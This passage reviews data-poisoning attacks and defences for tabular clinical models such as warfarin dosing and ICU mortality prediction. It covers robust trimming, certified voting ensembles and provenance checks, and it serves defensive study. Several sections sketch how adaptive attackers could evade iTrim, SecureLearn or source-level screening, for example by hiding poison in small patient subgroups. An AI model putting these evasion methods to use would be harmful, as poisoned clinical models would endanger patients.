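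Müller and colleagues tested iTrim against their own attack, Flip, which needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker takes rows from a similar dataset, picks those with the highest or lowest outcomes, and moves each outcome to the opposite end of the range, leaving the measurements unchanged. In tests on 26 tables, a poisoning rate of 4% doubled the error of most models. iTrim consistently outperformed a version of TRIM that always assumed a poisoning rate of 14%, especially when the true rate was much lower.

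The warfarin test used a poisoning rate of 2%. The dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so one dishonest contributor could poison about that much. The table below shows the average error in mg per week. A dose counts as acceptable if it is within 20% of the dose the patient needed.

| Model | Error, no poison | Error, 2% poison | Error, 2% poison with iTrim | Change in acceptable doses, no defence | Change in acceptable doses, iTrim |
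|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | −22.3% | 0.0% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | −22.3% | −1.1% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | −21.3% | +0.8% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | −21.1% | −0.5% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | −14.1% | −2.9% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | −11.4% | +2.8% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | +1.1% | +0.8% |

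The changes in acceptable doses are relative. For example, if 45% of patients would have received an acceptable dose without poisoned data, a 21% fall would leave about 36%. iTrim prevented nearly all of this harm.

Huber regression did just as well without iTrim, although it had failed badly in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that the two attacks changed different things. In a linear model, a row's influence on a coefficient is roughly its error multiplied by its value in that column. Huber regression caps the error but not the value. Flip changes only the outcome, so the cap is enough, but the attack by Jagielski and colleagues could also make measurements extreme. The poisoning rate in the earlier study was also up to ten times as high. A hospital that worries mainly about false outcomes could therefore start with Huber regression, which is already in standard software and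 doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning rate.

Müller and colleagues did not test iTrim against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to avoid creating a bend in the training error. Suppose 2% of the rows are poisoned and the model's prediction for each is off by a fifth of the outcome's range. These rows add about 0.0008 (0.02 × 0.2²) to the mean squared error. That is below iTrim's threshold of 0.001, so removing them would not produce a bend that iTrim could detect.

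### Fitting many small groups instead

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) responded to TRIM with a new attack and a new defence in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. Their attack, Nopt, maximises the model's error on the whole training set, including the poisoned rows already added, whereas the attack by Jagielski and colleagues targets the error on genuine data. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a higher error than the older attack on all four of their tables. On the warfarin table, the mean squared error with LASSO was 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the older attack. Wen and colleagues describe this as error on the training data, so part of the increase may come from the poisoned rows rather than from worse predictions for genuine patients.

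Their defence, Proda, relies on the chance that a small random group of rows contains no poison. The defender draws many groups of γ rows and fits a line to each group. For each line, the defender finds the n closest rows in the table and fits a new line to them. Proda then keeps the set of n rows with the smallest error. If the poisoning rate is α, the number of groups needed is

β = log ε / log(1 − (1 − α)^γ)

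where ε is the accepted risk that every group contains poison, which Wen and colleagues set at 1 in 100,000.

Each group must have at least one more row than the table has columns, so the number of groups needed grows very quickly with the number of columns. With three columns and a poisoning rate of 20%, 22 groups of four rows are enough. The full warfarin table in this study had 204 columns, which would need about 8 × 10²⁰ groups. At 1,000 groups per second, the search would take about 27 billion years. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only the first three columns, citing limits on computing power.

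The Proda paper criticises TRIM because it could in theory take an extremely long time to finish. In the paper's own comparison, however, TRIM took 0.02 seconds on average, while Proda took 807 seconds with groups of 50 rows.

Wen and colleagues also examined what happens when the defender assumes the wrong poisoning rate. These are the mean squared errors for the warfarin table, where the error without poison was 0.036:

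| Assumed rate | Real rate 4% | Real rate 12% | Real rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a poisoning rate higher than any realistic one, but Müller and colleagues found that high guesses do harm. The results probably differ because the two studies measured error differently. Wen and colleagues appear to have measured it on the rows that the defence kept. Discarding the rows that fit worst always lowers the measured error, which would explain how a poisoned table could end up with less than a tenth of the error of a clean one. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, so their result is a better guide to how a model would perform on new patients.

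### When the genuine patient has the larger error

TRIM, iTrim and Proda all assume that poisoned rows fit worse than genuine ones. This assumption fails if patient B in the invented dose table really needs 60 mg a week because of a rare gene variant, and the attacker gives row F a dose of 20 mg instead of 5. The five rows with the smallest total error are then A, C, D, E and F, so the best selection under TRIM's objective discards the genuine row B and keeps the poisoned row F. TRIM would do even worse if it started without row A, because it would stop immediately, keep row F and fit a line that falls as weight increases.

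This kind of poison is hard to detect in real warfarin data because models already make large errors on genuine patients. Even without an attack, the better models in the study by Müller and colleagues missed the correct dose by an average of about 8.5 mg a week. If those errors follow a bell curve, a poisoned row that is wrong by 15 mg would fit better than about 16% of genuine rows, so a defence that removed the worst-fitting 2% of rows would keep it.

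Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may keep some poisoned rows, but they argue that rows close to the genuine data can't do much damage. This is reasonable for the table as a whole. If 2% of rows record a dose that is 15 mg too low, the average recorded dose falls by only 0.3 mg. But an attacker could put all of those rows in a small group, such as elderly patients with a particular gene variant. If that group's genuine patients make up 4% of the table, the poisoned rows would be a third of the group and would lower its average recorded dose by 5 mg. A model flexible enough to fit the group separately would learn much of that shift.

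None of the three studies reported results for patients with unusual dose needs. Müller and colleagues came closest when they tested the effect of wrong guesses and showed that discarding genuine rows makes predictions worse overall. None of the studies tested missing fields, miscoded doses or changes in recording over time. Jagielski and colleagues explicitly assume that the data has been cleaned before training. If scattered errors affect most rows, there may not be enough clean rows for TRIM to keep.

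*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that an attacker may have aims other than causing the largest possible error, and that robust statistics struggle to identify carefully designed poison. It proposes a defence, BayesClean, that uses the predictive uncertainty of a Bayesian linear regression to decide which rows to reject, so the defender doesn't have to estimate the poisoning rate.

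In a standard Bayesian linear regression, that uncertainty depends on a row's measurements and not on its recorded outcome. A defence based on it might therefore keep patient B, whose weight is ordinary, but miss a false dose in a row with ordinary measurements. It could also reject genuine patients with rare combinations of measurements.

### Models that predict a class

Many clinical models predict a class, such as "died" or "survived", instead of a number. *De-Pois* (2021), which presents a defence meant to work against any poisoning attack, calls an earlier regression defence unsuitable for classifiers. A defender can still apply TRIM's basic idea to a classifier by repeatedly dropping the rows that the classifier fits worst. The training-loss filter described earlier does this only once, and the decoy attack by Koh and colleagues defeated it.

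Rare outcomes make this kind of trimming riskier. In the first section's example, 115 of 1,000 patients died, and the model missed 55 of those deaths. If the defender expected 5% poison, trimming would remove 50 rows. Patients who died despite a low predicted risk have some of the largest errors, so in the worst case all 50 rows would be genuine records of deaths, and the model would lose 43% of its examples of that outcome.

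Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, developed a defence called SecureLearn that works with decision trees and random forests as well as neural networks. It has three steps:

1. Compare each row's label with those of its seven nearest neighbours, and replace it with their most common label if that label has at least 40% of the votes.
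2. Remove rows that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. Add slightly altered copies of rows near the boundary between classes, so that small changes in the data have less effect on the model.

Adding altered copies is a form of adversarial training. The usual version follows the slope of a neural network's error, which trees don't have, so Paracha uses the importance of each column instead. The change to a value x is

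0.01 × sign(f × x + 0.001)

where f is the column's importance. Importance scores are normally zero or higher. If the values are too, as with lengths or pixel brightness, the sign is always positive and the formula simply adds 0.01 to every value. The importance of a column then makes no difference to the size or direction of the change.

Paracha tested SecureLearn with random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes and neural networks at poisoning rates of 10% to 20%. The attacks flipped labels at random, flipped the labels of the most distant rows, or added relabelled copies of genuine rows. The tests used two sets of handwritten digits and measurements of 150 iris flowers. They did not include clinical tables.

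SecureLearn's benefit over older methods varied. When the attack flipped the labels of the most distant rows at a rate of 20%, a random forest trained on postal digits had an average recall of 90% with SecureLearn, compared with 82% with the nearest-neighbour relabelling of Paudice and colleagues. For a decision tree trained on the other digit set, both methods achieved 78%. The thesis also compares SecureLearn with a method based on Reject on Negative Impact, but 35 of that method's 36 recall figures on flowers match those on one of the digit sets to two decimal places, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

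Paracha reports that accuracy never fell below 90%, but that figure makes the results look better than they were. Naive Bayes had a recall of only about 57% on one digit set, and because the ten digits are about equally common in that set, its ordinary accuracy should also be about 57%. A figure above 90% would make sense if the calculation treated each digit as a separate yes-or-no question. Each misread image would then cause two errors in ten answers, giving an accuracy of about 91%.

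With two outcomes, the 40% threshold has no effect, so the relabelling step is as risky for clinical data as the method of Paudice and colleagues. In a group of patients who each have a 30% risk of death, it would relabel about 87% of the deaths as survivals. Removing rows far from the average could then delete some of the sickest patients who remain.

Paracha's attacks were not designed to evade SecureLearn, and the thesis leaves testing against attackers with full knowledge of the system to future work. An adaptive attacker could add groups of eight or more nearly identical poisoned rows, so that all seven neighbours of each row have the same false label. The relabelling step would then leave the false labels in place. Paracha did test clusters of falsely labelled copies of genuine rows, but those copies lay among the originals, whose correct labels could outvote them.

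## What do certified defences guarantee on tables?

A certified defence, unlike a filter or a robust fitting method, comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned rows cannot change a given prediction. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence in full and the poisoned rows look ordinary, so it also covers in-range triggers and triggers made of empty fields.

### Splitting the table and taking a vote

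Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a simple method of this kind:

1. Calculate a number from each row's contents with a fixed formula, called a hash. Divide it by k, and use the remainder to assign the row to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. For a new patient, run all k models and return the most common answer.

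An added row lands in one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a patient will survive, a lead of 26 votes. At worst, each added row moves one vote from "survives" to "dies", which cuts the lead by two. After 12 added rows the vote is still 26 to 24. After 13 it is tied at 25 each, so the result depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number. The prediction is therefore safe against 13 added rows if "survives" has the lower number, and against 12 if it doesn't. In general, the safe number is

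⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, c′ is any other class, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Deleting a row has the same effect as adding one. Altering a row can count as two changes, because the new contents may move it to a different part, which deletes it from one part and adds it to another. The vote of 38 to 12 is then guaranteed to hold against only six altered rows. This matters in a hospital, where an insider may find it easier to edit records than to invent patients. If the attacker can change only outcomes, the defender can leave the outcome out of the hash, so that a row with a flipped label stays in its part and counts as one change. Similarly, a hospital could hash only a patient identifier that the attacker can't change, so that any edit to that patient's row would count as one change.

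The proof shows only that the models would have made the same prediction without the poison, and that prediction may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. CatBack may not meet this condition, because its shift can change the predictions of even an unpoisoned model.

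Levine and Feizi tested the method only on images. The last column below gives the number of added or deleted images at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
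| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model fewer rows to learn from. The digits are easy enough that more parts still gave a larger guarantee, but on the photographs the extra parts reduced both accuracy and the guarantee.

### Other ways of voting

Bagging is an older technique in which each model trains on m rows drawn at random from the whole table, with repeats allowed. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also gives a certificate. Let n be the number of rows and Δ the winning answer's lead as a share of the vote. The safe numbers below leave out a tiny rounding term.

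| Type of change | Safe number, rounded up | With n = 20,000, m = 100, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rows | n(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/m)) − 1 | 57 |
| Deleted rows | n(1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/m)) − 1 | 138 |
| Added rows | n((1 + Δ)^(1/m) − 1) − 1 | 81 |

Under this guarantee, an altered row counts as one change. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the defender estimates Δ from a limited number of models, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 models, each trained on 100 images of digits, the defence correctly classified 91.1% of test images and certified those results against 100 poisoned images. Jia and colleagues also tested only images.

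Later work refines these methods. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each row in several models to obtain larger certificates. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single attack could change at once, since the poison that changes one patient's prediction may not change another's. Such improvements may be limited, as *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as much as possible from few rows.

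*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) replaces the vote with the median for models that predict a number. Suppose 51 models each predict a patient's warfarin dose, and 45 of them predict 40 mg a week or less. The median stays at or below 40 mg as long as 26 models do, so an attacker would have to change at least 20 of them. On their best datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and 30% with 4% corrupted. They also point out that most certificates assume one poisoned row can make a model predict anything. Real models are often more stable, and checking how stable each one is can give larger certificates.

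### Rare outcomes in small parts

Miscoded values and changes in recording don't invalidate these proofs, because the proofs assume nothing about what genuine rows look like. But such errors and changes make the models less accurate and more likely to disagree, which reduces the winning answer's lead and therefore the certificate. Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. The table below splits 20,000 intensive-care stays, of which 13.5% ended in death, and assumes that ties go to the winning answer.

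| Parts | Stays per part | Deaths per part | Added rows covered, unanimous vote | Added rows covered, 70% to 30% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 54 | 25 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 13.5 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.7 | 500 | 200 |

With 1,000 parts, about 5% of the parts would contain no deaths. A model trained on 20 stays, each with hundreds of measurements, might well predict survival for nearly everybody. The votes would then be almost unanimous and the certificates close to 500 rows, but the ensemble would miss most of the deaths. A hospital should therefore check what share of deaths the ensemble both predicts correctly and certifies.

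Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, measured the drawbacks of splitting training data between models on real tables. They flipped between 2% and 11% of the training labels, always from the class of interest to the other class, like relabelling deaths as survivals. Their defence, which has no certificate, scores each row's risk from its distance to the class boundary, to its neighbours and to the class centres. The best version sends all the riskiest rows to one model, which has only one vote.

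On a table of spam e-mails, recall averaged 0.804 with no defence. Splitting by hash raised it by 0.014, and splitting by risk by 0.020. When no more than 5% of the labels were flipped, the risk-based versions did slightly worse on average than no defence. Bena and colleagues set the risk thresholds separately for each attack, but a hospital wouldn't know which attack to expect.

The other table, Musk2, describes molecules and had only 1,525 training rows. The ensembles reached a recall of 0.722 on it, compared with 0.793 for a single undefended model, even when the researchers gave the defence an exact list of the poisoned rows. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small table and the concentration of the poison in a few regions of the data. They had balanced the two classes in both tables beforehand, so a hospital dataset with few deaths would probably lose more recall.

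### When preprocessing breaks the proof

The proof requires that a poisoned row affect only the part of the table it is assigned to. Many hospitals would break this condition by scaling columns or filling in missing values with statistics from the whole table before splitting it.

Suppose 20,000 lactate results have an average of 1.8 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker adds one row with a lactate of 2,000. The standard deviation rises to about 14. If the hospital divides every lactate by the standard deviation, the scaled values in every part shrink to about a seventh of what they were, so that one row may change every model. A range check would reject a lactate of 2,000, but even if the attacker adds a lactate of 20, which moves the average by only 0.001, the proof no longer limits how many votes might change.

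Imputing missing values, coding categories by frequency, choosing columns and tuning the model's settings all have the same effect if they use the whole table. The mistake is easy to make. The image software that Levine and Feizi adapted took its scaling constants from the entire training set, so they changed it to calculate them separately for each part.

A hospital could do the same, but an average lactate from 20 stays, some without a lactate result, would be very rough. Steps that depend only on the row itself or on values fixed in advance would be better. Carrying a patient's last reading forward, converting units, filling gaps with a published normal value, and using a fixed list of categories are all safe.

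### When one source writes thousands of rows

A guarantee against 12 poisoned rows is of little use if a compromised hospital contributed 2,000 of the 20,000 training rows. Hashing would put about 40 of the hospital's rows in each of the 50 parts, so the attacker could influence every model.

The proof works with any fixed rule for assigning rows, so the defender could instead train one model per hospital. Suppose 15 hospitals' models vote 11 to 4. Three compromised hospitals could at worst narrow the vote to 8 to 7, however many rows they wrote. Nobody seems to have tested this on clinical records. Models from hospitals with different patients will disagree even without an attack, which reduces the lead, and a small hospital may have too few deaths to train a useful model. If one vendor supplies data for five of the hospitals, their rows should all go into a single part. The hospital named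 in each row must also be correct, because an attacker who can write rows under other hospitals' names can poison their models too.

Other attackers might control a column, for example through the software that delivers one laboratory's results. Splitting the data by rows can't help if every row is affected. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a method that splits the columns between models instead, so its guarantee holds up to a certain number of corrupted columns. The tests included two tables, on weather and house prices, but no clinical ones.

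### Proofs for a single model

Splitting is unnecessary if the defender can work out what an ordinary model would have learned from every possible version of the table. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, do this for decision trees with a program called Antidote. In their small example, a table has 13 rows, each labelled black or white, and up to two may be poisoned, so there are 92 possible clean tables. Antidote covers them all without building a tree for each. It works out which first question could be best in any of these tables, and then the range of possible proportions in the branch that the new input follows. That branch has nine rows, seven of them white. Removing up to two leaves between 5/7 and all of the remaining rows white, so the prediction is always white.

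Antidote is one of the few certified methods tried on medical data. Drews and colleagues tested it on two medical tables, one with 664 training rows on breast masses seen in mammograms and the other with 456 on breast tumours, and it proved some predictions robust on both. However, the trees were at most four questions deep, and columns of continuous measurements slowed it down badly. On handwritten digits with full greyscale values, every attempt at depth three ran out of time with 0.05% of the rows poisoned. The method is far from covering XGBoost, which may combine hundreds of trees.

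*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to handle flipped labels and people left out of the table entirely. The next table shows the share of test predictions that the extended method could certify when up to the stated percentage of labels might be wrong.

| Table | Training rows | 0.1% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
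|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,629 | 71.5% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income (census) | 32,561 | 72.9% | 34.8% | Out of memory |

These trees were only one or two questions deep. Results were worst on COMPAS, probably because its classes are hard to separate. Patients who die are also hard to separate from those who survive. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues could certify 50.4% of predictions for White women and none for Black people. A hospital that looked only at its overall certification rate could miss similar gaps between groups of patients.

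Their program also lets the defender specify which rows are in doubt. Restricting the flips to Black people with a positive label raised the COMPAS figure at 0.4% from 20.6% to 50.5%. A hospital could restrict the flips to one clinic's rows if it had good reason to trust the others.

For models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how far poison could move the model's parameters. The limits are valid but can be too loose to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes the worst case exactly by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. So far this works only for small linear models, and each certificate applies to only one random starting point and one order of the rows.

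### Do 100 to 500 poisoned rows always suffice?

Published attacks on tables have mostly used more poison than these certificates cover. CatBack poisoned 520 rows of what appears to be the same census data as Adult Income, where 0.4% is about 130 rows. The missing-field backdoor needed at most 85 of 21,139 intensive-care stays. To cover 85 altered rows with a 70% to 30% vote, a hospital would need to split its data into 425 parts, each with about 50 stays and seven deaths, assuming each altered row counts as only one change. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, but the hospital has no proof of it.

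Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack, whatever the size of the dataset. If they are right, a hospital gains no safety from collecting more records. The experiments they summarise had attack success rates of 60% to 95%, but none used tables. They explain the pattern by the way neural networks learn. Over three to five passes through the data, a network processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean samples there are.

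The claim can't be true of every model. In Levine and Feizi's test, half of the digit images were classified correctly, and adding 509 training images provably could not change those results. A defender who splits the data into parts can also get more protection from more rows. With 100 rows per part and a 70% to 30% vote among the models trained on the parts, a prediction is safe against 40 added rows if the table has 20,000 rows, and against 2,000 if it has a million.

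Without such a defence, whether a fixed number of poisoned rows is enough for a table of any size probably depends on how many genuine patients match the trigger. Suppose 0.1% of them do, and the attacker adds 100 poisoned rows. In a table of 20,000 there are 20 genuine matches, so 83% of the matching rows are poisoned. In a table of a million there are 1,000 genuine matches, so only 9% are poisoned. A decision tree that isolated the matching rows would learn the attacker's answer from the first table but not from the second. If no genuine patient matches, all the matching rows are poisoned, and a fixed number might be enough at any size. Attacks meant to cause general damage are different, because their effect on an average or a slope depends mainly on the poisoning rate.

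Fewer than 100 poisoned rows can also be enough. The Tabdoor study reports one success with 37 rows, and some attacks on models that read the table at prediction time need only one to three. The attacks on tables described so far mostly varied the poisoning rate but not the size of the table, so they can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned rows or their share of the table. A direct test would plant the same 100 poisoned rows in samples of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 rows from one large table, once with a trigger that some genuine rows match and once with a trigger that none do.

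## What can provenance checks establish?

A certificate against 40 poisoned rows is useful only if the hospital knows that no attacker could have written more than 40. The values in the table can't show this, so the hospital needs provenance, the record of each row's history.

Existing tools can prove that a value is unchanged and, with more effort, where it came from, but they can't prove that it is true. For example, if patient 4's lactate result is recorded as 7.4 mmol/L, these tools can show a hospital that nobody has changed the number since the laboratory recorded it and that it came from that laboratory, but not that the patient's lactate really was 7.4.

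### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short string that a fixed formula calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file, such as 7.4 to 1.4, produces a different string. A hospital can store the hash of its training table and recalculate it later to check for changes. The stored hash must be out of the attacker's reach, because anyone who can replace both the table and the hash can hide the change.

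A digital signature also identifies the source. The sender signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) propose protecting training data with cryptographic checks like these instead of using machine learning to detect poisoned data.

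Signatures on individual results don't show that somebody has deleted a result. A chained log can. In the design that Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues (2016), in *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop*, describe for medical databases, every change to the database gets a "witness":

w_i = H(w_{i−1} ‖ D_i ‖ t_i ‖ r_i)

Here H is the hash function, D_i is the i-th change, t_i is its time, r_i is a secret random number, and ‖ joins items end to end. Each witness includes the one before it, so altering or removing an old entry invalidates every later witness. An independent third party holds the starting value for the random numbers. To check the database, the third party replays the log from an old backup, recalculates each witness, and compares the result with the live database.

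The method works even against a database administrator who doesn't control the underlying machine. Kieseberg and colleagues had in mind a doctor who alters a record to hide a mistake, and a doctor who needs to prove that they didn't alter one. They assume that the data were correct when the doctor entered them. A later edit made through the hospital's normal software also gets a valid witness, but the log keeps the earlier entry and the time of the edit.

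### Standard ways to describe a record's history

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for describing how one record led to another, which hashes and signatures don't do. It distinguishes between entities (such as a test result or a table), activities (such as an extraction) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). A hospital can use it to record that a certain program derived a training table from certain results on behalf of a certain team.

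FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, includes a Provenance resource that follows the same model. Each entry points to the record it describes and can list who changed that record, when, and from what sources. It can also carry an optional digital signature. Without one, someone with write access could falsify the entry as easily as the lactate result. FHIR has a separate resource, AuditEvent, for logging events such as a user opening or editing a record.

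| Tool | Is the value unchanged? | Did it come from the named source? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored out of the attacker's reach | Yes | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes, if the private key is still secret | No |
| Chained log | Yes, and it exposes deletions | It identifies the account, if the log includes it | No |
| PROV or FHIR Provenance entry, unsigned | No | It names a source without proving it | No |
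| Comparison with an independent record | Sometimes | Sometimes | It provides evidence |

### From the analyser to the training table

The path below is typical, although hospitals differ in their systems and in how much they keep.

| Stage | What happens to patient 4's result | What the hospital can usually still trace |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser | It measures 7.4 mmol/L in a blood sample | Device, time and sample barcode |
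| Laboratory system | A technician accepts the result | Technician and any correction |
| Interface software | It converts the message for the health record | Sending system, but often not the device |
| Health record | Clinicians read the result | Patient, order and earlier versions |
| Data warehouse | It copies new results overnight | Value, unit and time, often only for the latest version |
| Training table | A program selects the highest lactate in 24 hours and converts the unit | A number in a column |

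Most of the value's history is lost in the last two stages. Even if the analyser signed its result, the signature covers the original message, not the 66.7 mg/dL in the table. Checking that number requires the signed message and the exact program that converted it.

A team can preserve the link between each cell and its original result by storing the result's identifier, its hash, and the version of the program that processed it. For imputed cells, the team can record the imputation method instead. The MIMIC-III mortality data have about 7.4 million filled cells, so at 100 bytes per cell these records would take up less than a gigabyte. It is harder to get every system that handles the data to pass on the identifiers. For a tabular foundation model, the team would also need to record which rows the model read for each prediction. Alparslan (2026) calls this requirement traceability in *Targeted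 In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*.

### Testing a whole source at once

Organisations mostly use provenance to investigate after something has gone wrong. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed using it before training. Their method extends Reject on Negative Impact from single rows to whole sources:

1. Group the untrusted rows by source, such as a device or user account.
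2. Train one model on all the untrusted rows and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on a separate set of trusted rows.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat for the remaining groups.

One row rarely changes a model's accuracy measurably, but 100 rows from the same source may. Testing each source once instead of testing each row also requires far fewer models.

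A second version works without trusted rows. The defender randomly assigns half of each source's rows to training and half to evaluation. To judge a source, the defender removes its rows from both halves, because false labels left in the evaluation half could make a poisoned source look useful. In a small simulation with 200 genuine rows and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the better model's predictions didn't match the false labels still in the evaluation half. Removing it from both halves raised the accuracy to 93%.

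Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version that uses trusted rows on simulated sensor data with two columns and two classes. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy in per cent. The comparison method is an improved version of Reject on Negative Impact.

| Rows per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Grouping by source | Comparison method | Trained on genuine rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
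| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 | 92.6 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0 | 72.8 | 52.2 | 93.0 |

Grouping by source helped a great deal when 30% of the devices were compromised, but it did worse than no defence when 10% were compromised and there were 50 rows per device. This is probably because the method discards a source if accuracy improves at all without it, which will happen by chance with some uncompromised sources. A hospital is more likely to have one compromised source among many than a third of its sources compromised at once, so the weaker results may be more relevant.

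*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues), adds a calibration step. The defender takes batches of trusted rows, each the size of one source, and measures how much accuracy changes when each is left out of training. A source is suspicious only if leaving it out improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still exceed that threshold, or 8 out of 50 honest hospitals. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest sources but miss more poisoned ones.

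Both versions have demanding requirements. In a test with ten honest devices, two compromised ones and 1,200 rows, the calibrated version needed at least 100 trusted rows to improve on no defence, and about 380 to nearly match the accuracy of a model trained without poison. In an intensive-care table where 11.5% of patients die, 380 rows would include only about 44 deaths. The version without trusted rows improved accuracy on handwritten digits only when fewer than 25% of the devices were compromised.

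### Wrong labels, thin poison and colluding sources

In all these experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned rows, honest devices sent only genuine ones, and nobody could forge a row's source. The experiments therefore did not test mislabelled sources or poison spread thinly over many sources, but simple arithmetic shows why these cases are a problem.

Suppose 50 hospitals contribute 400 rows each, and 200 of the 20,000 rows are poisoned. If all the poisoned rows come from one hospital, discarding that hospital's data removes them all. If each hospital contributes four poisoned rows, discarding any one hospital's data also removes 396 genuine rows and leaves the poisoning rate at 1%.

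An attacker who can falsify the source field could attribute poisoned records to several other hospitals without having access to them. They could also attribute all the poisoned records to one honest hospital, so that the defence discards that hospital's genuine records too. Innocent labelling errors can have a similar effect. For example, if the interface software puts its own name on every message, results from 30 clinics appear to come from a single source.

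The choice of group also matters. A dishonest clinician's 50 rows might be only 1% of a hospital's records but make up all the records from that clinician's account. Grouping by account would isolate them, but 50 rows may be too few to change a large model noticeably. For tables with many small sources, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest adding each source to 10 to 20 randomly chosen others, measuring its effect on that smaller set, and repeating this over several draws.

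When there are no trusted rows, two sources can also protect each other. In one simulation, source A's poison shifted the model's boundary between classes, and source B added falsely labelled rows just inside the shifted boundary. Without A's data, the model's predictions did not match B's labels and its measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. B could use a similar method to make an honest source look malicious. The proposed remedy is to re-check the other sources every time the defence catches one. This works in the example because B can be detected from its own rows, but with 50 hospitals the number of checks could rise from 50 to roughly 2,500.

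A backdoor barely affects accuracy, so neither version of the check is likely to detect one. Provenance would be more useful after somebody discovers the trigger, because the source field could show which account wrote the rows that contain it.

### False entries from people with valid logins

Suppose a doctor logs in with their own password and records patient 4, who died, as a survivor. The hash will match, the signature will be valid, and the log will correctly show who made the entry and when. No cryptographic check can detect the lie, because the doctor is authorised to write that field.

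A falsehood can also enter the data before any computer is involved. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a factory whose managers want a pollution model to overlook a harmful chemical. They can't alter the readings from the regulator's sensors, so they release the chemical beside the sensors on days when the air is otherwise clean. In a hospital, somebody could put patient 4's label on a tube of a healthy person's blood. The analyser would then sign an accurate measurement of the wrong person's blood. If recruits attended appointments with scripted histories, as in a scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, every resulting record would have perfect provenance.

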